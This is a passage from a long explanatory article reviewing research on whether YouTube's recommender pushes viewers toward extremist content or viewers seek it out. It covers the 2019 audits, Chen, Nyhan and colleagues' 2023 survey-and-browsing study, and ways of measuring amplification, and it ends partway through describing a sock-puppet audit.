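# Self-selection and algorithmic push in exposure to harmful content, and what the YouTube "rabbit hole" studies imply for testing AI recommenders and assistants

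## What is the difference between seeking harmful content and being pushed towards it?

Some people encounter harmful material online, such as extremist propaganda or dangerous medical advice, because they look for it. Others see it because a recommender, the system that chooses and orders the items a platform shows each user, selected it for them. Researchers have spent years trying to work out how much each cause contributes, mostly by studying YouTube. The same question now arises for AI assistants, which write answers to users' requests instead of selecting existing videos. The two causes are hard to separate, and much of the difficulty comes from how recommenders work.

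### How a recommender picks a video

YouTube holds billions of videos, too many to evaluate individually each time someone opens the site, so its recommender works in stages. A retrieval stage gathers a short list of candidates. A ranking stage then predicts whether this particular user would click on each candidate, how long she would watch it, and whether she would rate it well afterwards. It puts the videos with the best predictions at the top.

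*PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a retrieval system that YouTube now uses in production. The system is a language model adapted to take a person's watch history and generate short codes, each standing for a video the person is likely to engage with next. Engineers train it on logs of videos that users clicked, using a hand-made reward score to set how likely each click is to become a training example. The system's suggestions are therefore based on users' past choices.

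Clicks are only one signal. In a 2021 account of the system, YouTube says that it ranked videos by popularity in 2008, added watch time in 2012 because people often clicked on videos and then did not watch them, and later began asking viewers to rate what they had seen. The company also overrides the system's predictions by demoting videos that its classifiers mark as "borderline", its word for content that comes close to breaking the rules without doing so.

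A viewer can reach a video from the home page, the "Up next" panel, a search, a channel she subscribes to or a link on another site. According to YouTube's help pages, the home page relies mainly on watch history, and "Up next" mainly on the video being played. The route alone doesn't show whether she sought the video or was pushed towards it. The home page also draws on the subscriptions she chose, and she may have picked up the words she types into a search from a video the system suggested earlier.

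### One viewer, two causes

Suppose a woman opens YouTube to find a half-hour workout, and YouTube shows her a video promoting a ten-day water-only fast next to it. Being shown the video is *exposure*, whether or not she opens it, and opening it is *consumption*.

The cause depends on what would have happened if the panel had shown something else, which nobody can observe directly. If she had been reading about fasting for months and would have found such a video anyway, it is *self-selection*, even though she clicked on a recommendation. If she would otherwise have finished her workout and closed the page, it is *algorithmic push*, because she would not have watched such a video if the system had not chosen to show it.

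*Amplification* means showing more of something than a baseline would. Suppose 3% of her suggestions are fasting videos, compared with 1% of a chronological feed of new uploads from channels she follows and 5% of the results when she searches for ways to lose weight. Her suggestions amplify fasting videos relative to the feed but reduce them relative to the search results.

If she watches the fasting video to the end, her home page offers two more the next day. She watches one and subscribes to the channel, and by the end of the month she is searching for "21-day fast". A researcher will classify her as a seeker if recording starts at that point, but as pushed if it covers only the first evening, and either label would be partly right.

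Several groups have modelled this loop. In the simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the recommender scores items for each user, shows the highest-scoring ones, and adapts to what users choose. Users can also choose on their own from items they already know about, based on a separate score for their intrinsic preferences. Real viewing records lack this second score. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) uses simulations to show that when designers train a recommender on choices that earlier recommendations influenced, users' behaviour becomes more alike without a matching gain in usefulness to them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, find that people in their model who are aware of the influence can limit the drift in their opinions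 by consuming less. These models don't establish how strong the loop is on any real platform.

### How the rabbit-hole claim arose

The idea that YouTube's loop always leads towards the extreme reached a wide public in March 2018, when the *New York Times* published *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018). She wrote that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, her recommendations included white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened a second account to watch Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and ended up among conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She concluded that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

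Her explanation was commercial. YouTube sells advertising and so profits from the time people spend on the site, and its algorithm had apparently found that people stay for content more extreme than what they started with. She compared the site to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food, alters its customers' tastes in the process, and then pleads that it only serves what they want. (YouTube's present advice to creators, that "the algorithm follows the audience", is not far from the restaurant's plea.)

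This was thin evidence, drawn from a couple of accounts and a handful of topics, with no count of how often anything happened. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had reached similar conclusions. Other outlets made stronger claims. Reason (2022) recalled a *Daily Beast* headline about a "far-right radicalization factory". The same article quotes Kevin Roose's 2019 account in the *New York Times*, a prominent telling of the rabbit-hole story that nevertheless included both causes. In it, some young men find far-right videos by accident and others seek them out.

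YouTube responded in January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed feature on where its recommendations led (Kelleher, *Up Next*, 2019). It announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation, a change it expected to affect under 1% of the videos on the site. The videos stayed up, and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. In June, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that US views of such content from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported more than 30 changes by December and an average 70% drop in US watch time of this content from recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to.

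It is easy to read too much into the 70% figure. It compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January, when YouTube first acted, and there is no control group. In between, YouTube also started removing supremacist videos, which may account for some of the drop. The figure also excludes subscribers, which is a large omission if Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, are right that subscribers supplied most of the views of extremist channels in 2020. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues also point out that nobody had independently checked the company's claims against records of what people did.

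### Two audits, two conclusions

Meanwhile, two groups of researchers had studied the recommendations directly. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary media channels with three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcasters who discuss contentious subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the "Alt-right" openly promotes ideas like a white ethnostate.

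They first tracked people through more than 72 million comments. Users who had once commented only on the milder communities' videos kept appearing in the comments on Alt-right videos. Of the users with light exposure to the Alt-right in 2018, 23.3% had come from the Alt-lite and 7.6% from the Intellectual Dark Web, while no more than 6% had come from media channels at any level of exposure. They then mapped over 2 million recommendations, collected between May and July 2019, and simulated a viewer who followed five in a row at random. Starting from the Alt-lite, this viewer reached an Alt-right channel about 1 time in 25 through recommended channels, but only about 1 time in 2,000 through recommended videos.

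Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, gathered the video recommendations that an anonymous visitor would get on 816 political channels. Only YouTube knows how often it really shows a given suggestion, so they estimated it:

impressions from A to B = (recommendations from A to B ÷ all recommendations from A) × views of A × 10

The ten is the number of suggestions they counted per video. On this estimate, traffic flowed towards more mainstream channels. Partisan right-wing channels, the group that includes Fox News, received 5.5 million more impressions from conspiracy channels than they sent back, and white-identitarian channels received almost none from any group. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm steers viewers away from extremist content. They found partial support for only one common criticism, that viewers of radical content are shown more of it.

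McCann replied in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the result holds only for people who are new to YouTube and have no viewing history. This is a good objection, and Ledwich and Zaitsev themselves list anonymity as their main limitation. It matters less for "Up next", where the current video is the main signal, than it would for the home page. It also applies to Ribeiro and colleagues, who did not account for personalisation.

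The two audits disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found very few video recommendations pointing to the far right. The 1-in-25 figure comes from channel recommendations, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not analyse. Ribeiro and colleagues' most striking result, the migration of commenters, does not measure the recommender's effect, because people may have moved after a suggestion, a guest appearance, a link from a forum or a change of mind that began elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that they can say little about why people moved. Neither audit could test the system Tufekci had used. Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations after the January 2019 change, and Ledwich and Zaitsev limit their verdict to the algorithm "at the current state".

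### Rabbit holes and filter bubbles

Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, reviewed 23 studies of YouTube and found that 14 implicated the recommender in leading to problematic content, seven gave mixed results and two did not implicate it. Their definition covers both a harmless channel leading to a problematic video and a problematic video leading to more of the same. The second is a different phenomenon, so the 14 studies may not all be evidence of a rabbit hole.

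A *filter bubble* is a run of recommendations similar to what the user already consumes, while a *rabbit hole* leads to steadily more extreme content. If the woman with the workout watches one ten-day fast and then gets a page full of ten-day fasts, she is in a filter bubble. If the suggestions go from skipping breakfast to three days without food, then to ten, then to thirty, she is in a rabbit hole. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, explain that demonstrating a rabbit hole requires showing both that the user's preferences lead to congenial recommendations and that those recommendations become more extreme over time. They note that many YouTube studies address only the first part.

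Nine of the 23 studies in the review supported the existence of a filter bubble, and only four took personalisation into account. These results are therefore decent evidence that YouTube recommended more harmful videos to people already watching them, but rather weak evidence that it gradually led other people to such videos.

### Four ways to study the question

Later research relies mostly on four designs.

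- A *sock puppet* study uses automated accounts that imitate users to record what the platform shows, but it cannot tell how real people would choose.
- A *browsing panel* follows the pages that real people visit, usually without the recommendations they saw and ignored.
- The *paired design* joins each person's survey answers to records of what that person was shown and did, though it cannot tell whether earlier recommendations helped to form the attitudes in the survey.
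- In a *randomised experiment* chance decides which recommendations people get, so researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the recommendations, but typically only over a short period and in a partly artificial setting.

The two 2019 audits most closely resemble sock-puppet audits, but they don't use a watch history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), an audit whose title echoes Tufekci's, argues that this omission matters because a puppet without a history never sets off the feedback loop that real users experience.

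### Why the answer matters

A platform can do a great deal by changing its ranking if push explains most of the harm, but the same change does little if people mostly seek the material out, because the videos are still there for anyone who searches or subscribes. Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* argues that after 2019 attention stayed on the algorithm while YouTube remained a major site for extremist content. Seeking calls for other remedies, such as moderation, rules about what a platform will host, or help for users. Yesilada and Lewandowsky suggest switching off autoplay and showing people short videos that teach them to spot manipulative arguments. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) also considers supply, treating extremism as a product of both what platforms encourage creators to make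 and what viewers want.

Ledwich and Zaitsev thought YouTube's deletion of content might be ill-advised because banned creators move to sites like BitChute, where no recommender directs their viewers back towards mainstream content.

An older YouTube measure suggests that the choice between remedies is not so clear-cut. In 2017 the company limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos without removing them, and Google reported that views of those videos fell by 80% on average. YouTube introduced all the limits together, so we can't tell from this figure which one caused the drop. But if the figure is roughly right, most of those views came from people who were not determined to find the videos, and who may have wanted them enough to click but not enough to search.

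## What did the study that paired a survey with browsing records find on YouTube?

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of Americans about their views, recorded the recommendations YouTube showed them during the second half of 2020, and checked which ones they followed. Neither of the 2019 audits had surveyed real users or recorded what YouTube showed them. The study covered two classes of potentially harmful channel, "alternative" and the more radical "extremist". A small number of people did nearly all the viewing of both. Most of them subscribed to such channels, and YouTube's recommendations rarely led anyone else there. This is probably the best observational evidence on the rabbit-hole claim, although some of the numbers are based on a handful of people and several are easy to misread.

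### Who took part

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 4,000 members of its online panel. Half were a nationally representative sample, 1,000 had expressed strong resentment towards women or Black Americans in an earlier survey, and 1,000 said they used YouTube several times a day or more. Chen and colleagues added the last two groups because they were more likely to come across harmful channels. They then gave people from over-represented groups less weight to bring the results closer to the US adult population.

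Participants who used Chrome or Firefox could install a browser extension for extra pay, and 1,181 did. The extension logged the pages they visited between 21 July and 31 December 2020, for a median of 133 days per person. When someone opened a YouTube video, the extension also saved a copy of the page, including the list of suggested videos, which usually had 20 entries. The saved pages contained about 8.3 million suggestions, including the ones people ignored. The recommendation counts leave out the home page, and the extension recorded nothing on phones or in other browsers.

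The resentful group mattered most to the study but was the least likely to install the extension. Fewer than 10% did, which left 97 people, compared with about 39% of the representative sample and 31% of the heavy YouTube users. Some of those who didn't install it may have used a different browser. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) report in the supplement to a preprint of the paper that, even after weighting, only 20% of installers were Republicans, compared with 31% of everyone surveyed. The channels in question are mostly on the far right, so the study may well have missed part of their audience.

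People might also avoid embarrassing videos once they know that researchers can see them. To check this, Chen and colleagues used browser history from the three months before people installed the study's extension. After installation, the share of time people spent on alternative and extremist channels rose by 0.66 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.78, so there was no detectable change. This is only partly reassuring, because these channels made up about 3.5% of all video views, and with a margin of error that wide, the test could have missed a fairly large change in either direction.

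### Which channels counted as harmful

Nobody could watch and classify every video, so Chen and colleagues classified channels, using lists that other researchers and journalists had already made.

The study describes alternative channels as ones that discuss controversial topics in a way that tries to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. Its list of 322 channels combines the men's-rights and "anti-social justice warrior" channels from Ledwich and Zaitsev's audit, the Intellectual Dark Web and Alt-lite channels from Ribeiro and colleagues' audit, and a set of influencers that the researcher Becca Lewis had mapped. The list includes Steven Crowder, Candace Owens and Joe Rogan, whose channel accounted for 26.0% of the time participants spent on alternative channels. Readers who doubt that Rogan belongs on a list of potentially harmful channels have reason to give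 the alternative-channel results less weight.

The extremist list has 290 channels, including those of David Duke and Stefan Molyneux. Its largest source is a set of 157 channels compiled by the journalist Aaron Sankin. He drew on the lists of groups that monitor extremism and on recommendations on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Sankin called his fuller list "less than scientific". Just over a third of the 290 channels appeared on at least two source lists.

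This method counts every video on a listed channel, including harmless ones. It also puts any unlisted channel into a residual category, "other", along with music and cookery, so an extremist channel too new or obscure to be listed would count as harmless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on channel labels and may have missed some channels.

The researchers also had to infer subscriptions, because they had no access to anyone's subscription list. They read the button on each saved page, which shows whether the viewer already subscribes to that video's channel. A person who subscribed to an extremist channel but didn't open any of its videos during the study would look like a non-subscriber.

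### A small and lopsided audience

Chen and colleagues found that 91% of participants visited YouTube, but most never watched a video from either class of channel.

| | Alternative channels | Extremist channels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who watched at least one video | 15.4% | 6.1% |
| Share of all video views | 2.96% | 0.51% |
| Participants who account for 80% of viewing time | 1.7% | 0.6% |
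| Views from subscribers to the channel itself | 60.8% | 54.7% |
| Views from subscribers to any channel of that class | 92.9% | 84.7% |
| Average weekly viewing, subscribers who watched | 62.2 minutes | 14.6 minutes |
| Average weekly viewing, non-subscribers who watched | 0.2 minutes | 0.04 minutes |

By comparison, 43.5% of participants watched something from a mainstream news channel, and people who didn't subscribe to any such channel accounted for 38.4% of the views.

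The last row of the table shows that a non-subscriber who watched an extremist channel spent about two and a half seconds a week on it, or well under a minute over the whole study. Many of these people presumably clicked on something, saw what it was and left. Chen and colleagues report that the heaviest viewers of alternative channels spent a median of 29 hours a week on YouTube as a whole, compared with about 12 minutes for the median participant.

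The 61% and 55% figures are the proportions of views that came from subscribers. Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), a university news release about the study, incorrectly gives them as proportions of viewers. Only 39.0% of the people who watched an alternative channel watched one they subscribed to, and for extremist channels the figure was 51.7%. So subscribers accounted for most of the viewing, but many of the people who watched did not subscribe and watched very little.

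The concentration also makes the results fragile. In a first draft of the paper, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues gave the counts behind the percentages: 17 heavy viewers of alternative channels and nine of extremist ones, with five people in both groups. The published interval for the 0.6% figure runs from 0.0% to 4.6%. The intervals for shares of views are much narrower (53.1% to 56.2% for the 54.7% figure), but that is roughly the width one would get by treating several thousand views as independent observations. Views aren't independent when nine people do most of the watching, and a slightly different nine could have given a noticeably different result.

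### Who the viewers were

To learn what kind of people watch these channels, Chen and colleagues used answers that 851 of the participants had given in late 2018 to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. Four questions measured racial resentment, for instance by asking whether Black Americans could be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. Two measured hostile sexism, for instance by asking whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Both scores run from 1 to 5.

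The researchers then fitted a model of weekly viewing time, which in simplified form is:

log(expected minutes) = log(weeks recorded) + b₁ × hostile sexism + b₂ × racial resentment + other terms

The other terms cover feelings towards Jews, age, sex, race and education. Because the equation uses logarithms, each extra point of hostile sexism multiplies expected viewing time by e to the power b₁. For alternative channels b₁ was 1.7, so each point multiplied expected viewing time by about 5.5. For extremist channels b₁ was 1.6, so each point multiplied it by about five, with an interval from roughly 1.5 to 16. For mainstream news b₁ was zero.

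This model predicts that someone with the lowest sexism score watches alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week and someone with the highest score watches for 383 minutes (over six hours). The second estimate is imprecise because it comes from the steep end of an exponential curve, and its interval runs from 76 to 1,933 minutes.

Racial resentment did not help predict viewing once the model included hostile sexism, but it may still matter. The two scores have a correlation of 0.84, which makes their associations with viewing hard to separate, and each predicts viewing in a model that omits the other. Feelings towards Jews showed no association with viewing, which is somewhat surprising given how often such channels target Jews.

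The link between sexism and viewing is more robust for alternative channels than for extremist ones. When Chen and colleagues add party identification to the model, the coefficient for alternative channels stays at 1.5, but the one for extremist channels falls to 0.75 with a standard error of 0.49, which is not distinguishable from zero. They reasonably left party out of their main model because watching these channels might itself change a person's party, and controlling for an effect of viewing can distort the estimate. But in another check, which separates whether people watch at all from how much they watch, hostile sexism predicts whether someone watches extremist channels but not for how long. It seems safe to say that viewers of both kinds of channel tended to hold more sexist views, though the size of the link is less certain for extremist channels.

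### What YouTube recommended, and to whom

YouTube's suggestions formed a fairly strong filter bubble, because they depended heavily on what the person was already watching. On videos from alternative channels, 47.9% of suggestions led to other alternative-channel videos, and on videos from extremist channels, 41.1% led to other extremist-channel videos. Suggestions for alternative or extremist videos were very rare on mainstream news and everything else, which made up 96.4% of views.

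Viewers of extremist channels also tended to follow the more radical suggestions. Alternative or extremist channels made up 54.3% of the suggestions they saw on those videos, but 73.8% of the suggestions they followed. On videos from alternative channels, the shares were similar, at 50.3% of the suggestions shown and 53.7% of those followed.

Chen and colleagues found that people who subscribed to no extremist channels received 55.3% of YouTube's recommendations to extremist-channel videos and accounted for about half of the cases in which someone followed such a recommendation. Subscribers to at least one extremist channel received the other 44.7% of the recommendations.

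The explanation is that there were so many more of them. Subscribers to extremist channels were about 3% of participants, so the remaining 97% shared the 55.3% between them. Per person, a subscriber received about 26 times as many of these recommendations as a non-subscriber. The absolute numbers were small as well. The extension recorded 17,360 recommendations to extremist-channel videos, and if 55.3% of them went to non-subscribers, each non-subscriber saw fewer than ten on average over the whole study, out of about 7,000 recommendations of all kinds. (The average probably hides a lot of variation, since a non-subscriber who watched alternative channels would have seen many more than one who watched only cookery.)

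It is therefore true both that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to non-subscribers and that most recommendations to those channels went to non-subscribers. The low rate is more relevant to an ordinary user's risk, but the non-subscribers' share matters more to a company deciding which recommendations to remove, because it could eliminate over half of the recommendations to extremist channels by no longer showing them to non-subscribers.

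Non-subscribers accounted for only 15.3% of the views of extremist channels but about half of the followed recommendations. Recommendations were thus a more important route, relative to other routes, for non-subscribers than for subscribers, who had plenty of other ways to reach those channels.

These shares deserve caution because they changed a lot between versions of the paper. In the first draft, Chen and colleagues reported that subscribers received 66.1% of the recommendations to extremist channels and made 82.8% of the follows. The published figures are 44.7% and 49.0%. The main reason seems to be that the researchers applied survey weights to these figures only in later versions. Weighting is the right approach for describing the US population, but a change this large suggests that a few people with large weights have a lot of influence on the result. There were also only 174 followed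 recommendations to extremist channels. Although the exact split changed, non-subscribers had a far lower rate per person in both versions.

### Counting rabbit-hole events

Before this study, people who argued about rabbit holes had rarely defined the term. Chen and colleagues set four conditions and applied them in order, so each row of the table below includes only cases that also meet the conditions above it. The last column gives the unweighted case counts from the paper's first draft.

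| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants | Cases in first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% | 794 |
| The recommendation leads to a more extreme class of channel than the current one | 0.07% | 5.4% | 376 |
| The person does not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% | 108 |
| The person does not subscribe to any channel of the same class | 0.01% | 3.0% | 60 |

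A case that meets all four conditions is a *rabbit-hole event*. For example, someone who subscribes to no alternative channel watches a film review and follows a suggestion to an alternative channel. If she already subscribes to a different alternative channel, the case fails the fourth condition. A move from one alternative channel to a much angrier one fails the second condition, because both channels belong to the same class.

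Events that ended at an extremist channel were rarer still, at 0.002% of visits and 1.0% of participants.

These percentages are tiny partly because the denominator is every video visit by every participant, and most visits had nothing to do with politics. When we count people instead of visits, about 1.0% of participants had an event that ended at an extremist channel, and 6.1% watched an extremist channel at all. So roughly one in six of those who watched one arrived this way at least once, a small but not negligible share. Chen and colleagues also point out that even a low rate can affect many people on a platform of YouTube's size.

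Chen and colleagues describe three of the sequences that led to extremist channels:

- One participant searched for Dinesh D'Souza, whose channel is on the alternative list, watched a video there, and followed a recommendation to PragerU, which is on the extremist list.
- Another went from a video by English Heritage to one called "Stop The Steal.us" on an alternative channel, and then followed a recommendation to an extremist-list channel's video about evidence of election fraud.
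- A third watched a *WIRED* video about the races of Middle-earth and followed a recommendation to a video about the ancient history of Ireland, on a channel called Survive the Jive.

Only the second case looks much like the rabbit hole Tufekci described. The first participant searched for an alternative channel by name, so YouTube is responsible for the last step at most. The third made the biggest jump the categories allow, from "other" straight to "extremist", but the video's title suggests it was about Celts and Vikings. The channel's label doesn't show whether the video was harmless history or a mild introduction to a channel with a more extreme message.

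Chen and colleagues also checked whether people became more likely to watch alternative or extremist channels the longer they stayed on the site, which comes closer to testing whether people follow one recommendation after another. They divided each person's viewing into sessions, ending one when, for example, the person spent more than ten minutes on a page that wasn't a video. The probability of watching either type of channel stayed roughly flat as sessions went on, and long sessions did not contain a higher proportion of such videos. This is good evidence against a shift toward these channels within one evening, particularly as sessions of eleven or more videos accounted for 77% of all videos watched. It doesn't address change over weeks or months, which is the timescale in most personal stories about radicalisation.

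Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Viewing on phones, unlisted channels and the scarcity of committed viewers in the sample are reasons to think the true number is higher. But it could also be lower, because subscriptions were inferred, and some people who seemed not to subscribe to any channel of a class may have done so. On balance, the count is more likely to be too low than too high, but nobody can say by how much.

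### Links from outside YouTube

Recommendations brought in few people. To see how viewers arrived, Chen and colleagues looked at the page each person had open immediately before the video. This page was outside YouTube 52.4% of the time for alternative channels and 46.6% for extremist channels. Both figures are slightly higher than the 36–41% in an earlier browsing panel by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who didn't count search engines.

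The paper's title gives these external links the same prominence as subscriptions, which may slightly overstate their role. Outside pages also came before 41.7% of mainstream news views and 41.1% of views of everything else. The shares for the harmful channels were about five to eleven percentage points higher.

The kind of referring site is more distinctive. Lightly moderated alternative social media sites such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9.3% of extremist-channel views despite having few users. Chen and colleagues also found that, of the outside pages that led to extremist channels, 12% were on Twitter, 8% on Google and 6% on Facebook. The largest single source, at 14%, was Twitchy, a small site that they class as alternative social media. Its share was 29% in the first draft. The habits of one or two participants could put a site that small at the top of the list.

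Within YouTube, 21.3% of extremist-channel views came directly after another extremist-channel video, and 3.8% came after an alternative-channel video. Only 0.8% of alternative-channel views followed an extremist-channel video, but participants watched almost six times as many alternative-channel videos as extremist ones, so the number of moves in each direction was about equal.

The figures for previous pages are also hard to reconcile with the count of followed recommendations. Around three in ten views of alternative and extremist channels came straight after another YouTube video. Yet followed recommendations to these channels made up 0.17% of visits, while the channels had about 3.5% of views, which suggests that the researchers could match at most about one view in twenty to a recommendation. Playlists, links in video descriptions and switching between tabs could explain some of the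 difference. Suggestions that the extension failed to capture could also explain some of it, in which case the figures in the first row of the table of conditions and the rows below it are too low.

### What happened before the recording began

The attitude scores date from November and December 2018, more than a year and a half before the extension recorded anything. This gap strengthens the design because viewing in 2020 can't have influenced answers from 2018. If the survey had taken place at the end of 2020, a link between sexism and viewing could mean that the videos had made people more sexist.

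Viewing in 2017 could have shaped the attitudes measured in the 2018 survey, which came just before YouTube changed its recommendations in January 2019. A man who scored high on hostile sexism in 2018 might have always held those views and looked for channels that shared them. Or YouTube might have recommended such a channel to him in 2016, and he might have absorbed its views, subscribed, and appeared in the 2020 data as a resentful subscriber watching what he had chosen. The records would look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues say they can't make causal claims for this reason.

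The same history could also have lowered the count of rabbit-hole events. If the people most likely to follow extreme recommendations had already done so before 2019, many of them would have subscribed by 2020, and the third and fourth conditions would exclude them. The study would then find few events even if the recommendations were harmful, because few susceptible people would be left to count. It is also hard to tell how far a subscription shows what somebody wanted.

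Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, goes slightly further than the paper. In the release from Dartmouth, he reads the correlation between earlier sexism and viewing time "as suggesting that people are seeking this content out". His interpretation is plausible and fits the findings on subscriptions and outside links. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that personal preferences are an important factor, but they add that the results leave open whether recommendations first introduced viewers to the content. The 2020 data are mostly evidence about what kept an existing audience watching, and much less about how that audience formed.

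### From "disturbingly common" to "rare"

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues had published an earlier analysis of the project, *Exposure to Alternative & Extremist Content on YouTube*, with the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and other forms of hate. They reported that 22.1% of participants had watched an alternative channel and 9.2% an extremist one, and called this "disturbingly common". These figures are higher than those in the later paper at least partly because the researchers also counted browsing from the three months before people installed the extension. They had no subscription data at that stage.

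Yesilada and Lewandowsky accordingly placed the earlier report among the studies that link the recommender to filter bubbles. Readers of the 2023 paper mostly took it as evidence in YouTube's favour. Tiffany (2023) wrote in the *Atlantic* article *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole* that YouTube's crackdown "seems to have worked", but conceded in the same summary that the world will never know what was happening before. Because the study has no recordings from before 2019, it can't show that the crackdown changed anything.

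The evidence of a filter bubble was at least as strong in the published paper as in the earlier report. In the earlier report, 37.6% of the suggestions on alternative-channel videos led to other videos of that kind, as did 29.3% of those on extremist-channel videos, and both figures are more than ten points higher in the published paper. The difference was that the researchers could now see how many of the people in the bubble had subscribed, and had defined a rabbit hole precisely enough to count how rarely others fell into one. Nyhan told Dartmouth that YouTube was still hosting the channels for free and "funneling" their videos to subscribers, which he considered a serious concern in itself.

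## What would people have watched without the recommender's suggestions?

Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of the viewing they recorded was due to algorithmic push, because they could not know what the same people would have watched without YouTube's suggestions. The most direct attempt to estimate this, published in 2024, found that automated accounts that followed only YouTube's suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the real users they had copied. This is good evidence that the recommender alone does not lead the typical partisan viewer towards the extremes, but much weaker evidence about what people would watch without a recommender.

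### Amplification compared with what?

A claim that a recommender amplifies something compares two shares:

amplification = share of such content in the recommender's selection ÷ share under the baseline

A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. Suppose again that 3% of the suggestions shown to the woman with the workout are fasting videos. The figures below are invented to show how much the ratio depends on its denominator.

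| Baseline | Fasting videos under the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Time order: new uploads from channels she follows | 1% | 3 |
| Random choice from everything on YouTube | 0.1% | 30 |
| Her own viewing over the past month | 10% | 0.3 |
| What she would watch with no recommender | Unknown | Unknown |

Studies of social media feeds usually use a time-ordered feed as the baseline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) drew on an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily users on a reverse-chronological feed. It found that in six of seven countries the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, made a similar comparison without the company's help. They ran 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter)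 for 24 days from the US election of November 2024, and a language model controlled each account according to a fixed persona. The algorithmic "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the time-ordered "Following" feed.

A time-ordered feed can still reflect the recommender's influence, though, because it shows accounts that the user follows, and she may have found some of them through recommendations. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) has the same problem in its simulation. It has no data on who follows whom, so it treats a user as following anyone whose posts she engaged with in the previous period. If the recommender influenced whom she engaged with, it also influenced the simulated feed.

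Random choice avoids this problem, but people don't choose at random. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares several recommenders by how many items with warnings for content such as gore or pornography they suggest, relative to each user's own history. On one dataset, random selection amplified such items the most. Random selection favours no type of item, so this result presumably reflects how rarely those users chose such items themselves. A personalised recommender amplified them the least, and consistently suggested fewer than users had already chosen. On another dataset, recommending the most popular items produced the most amplification.

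The user's own path is a natural baseline if the worry is that a system makes someone's habits worse. The baseline can also be the account's own earlier feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gives bots an interest and compares the share of matching videos in their feeds before and after personalisation sets in. This measures how strongly TikTok responds to an interest, but a system that simply gives people what they came for would also score as a strong amplifier.

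To separate algorithmic push from self-selection, researchers need the last row of the table. They can simulate or approximate it, and most of the disagreement about YouTube comes from their different substitutes for it.

### A panel of viewers and 100,000 bots

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from a panel run by the research company Nielsen. The records run from January 2016 to December 2019 and contain 21.4 million video views. They include the three years before YouTube changed its recommendations, a period Chen and colleagues could not observe.

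The researchers labelled 974 channels, mostly by merging the lists from the two 2019 audits. News made up 11% of viewing, and most of that news came from mainstream sources. The far-right audience was small and shrank slightly over the four years, though its total watch time rose slightly. "Anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposition to progressive social movements, gained both viewers and watch time.

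People reached far-right videos from another YouTube video 36% of the time and from a page outside YouTube 41% of the time. The "Up next" panel and autoplay accounted for at most about 36%, because people can also move between videos in other ways. That figure excludes the home page, which the recommender also fills but the researchers counted separately. They found no trend towards more extreme videos within a viewing session, and viewers of far-right channels tended to visit far-right sites elsewhere on the web. The researchers concluded that people's own preferences explained most of what they watched.

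The session result is a little less secure because about a fifth of the videos, including those of the banned conspiracy channel InfoWars, were no longer available through YouTube's interface for researchers. The researchers trained a model to infer the missing labels, partly from what people had watched just before and after. If somebody went from an ordinary video to a far-right one that YouTube later deleted, the model would be less likely to label the second video as far-right because the first was ordinary. This could hide some of the jumps the researchers were looking for. Like most browsing panels, this one also has no record of what YouTube offered viewers.

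Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, instead recorded YouTube's recommendations. This is the published version of the audit whose earlier title echoed Tufekci's. They created 100,000 sock puppets, divided them into five political groups, and had each puppet watch 100 videos of its assigned slant for 30 seconds each. They then collected each puppet's home page and had the puppet follow "Up next" suggestions for up to 20 steps.

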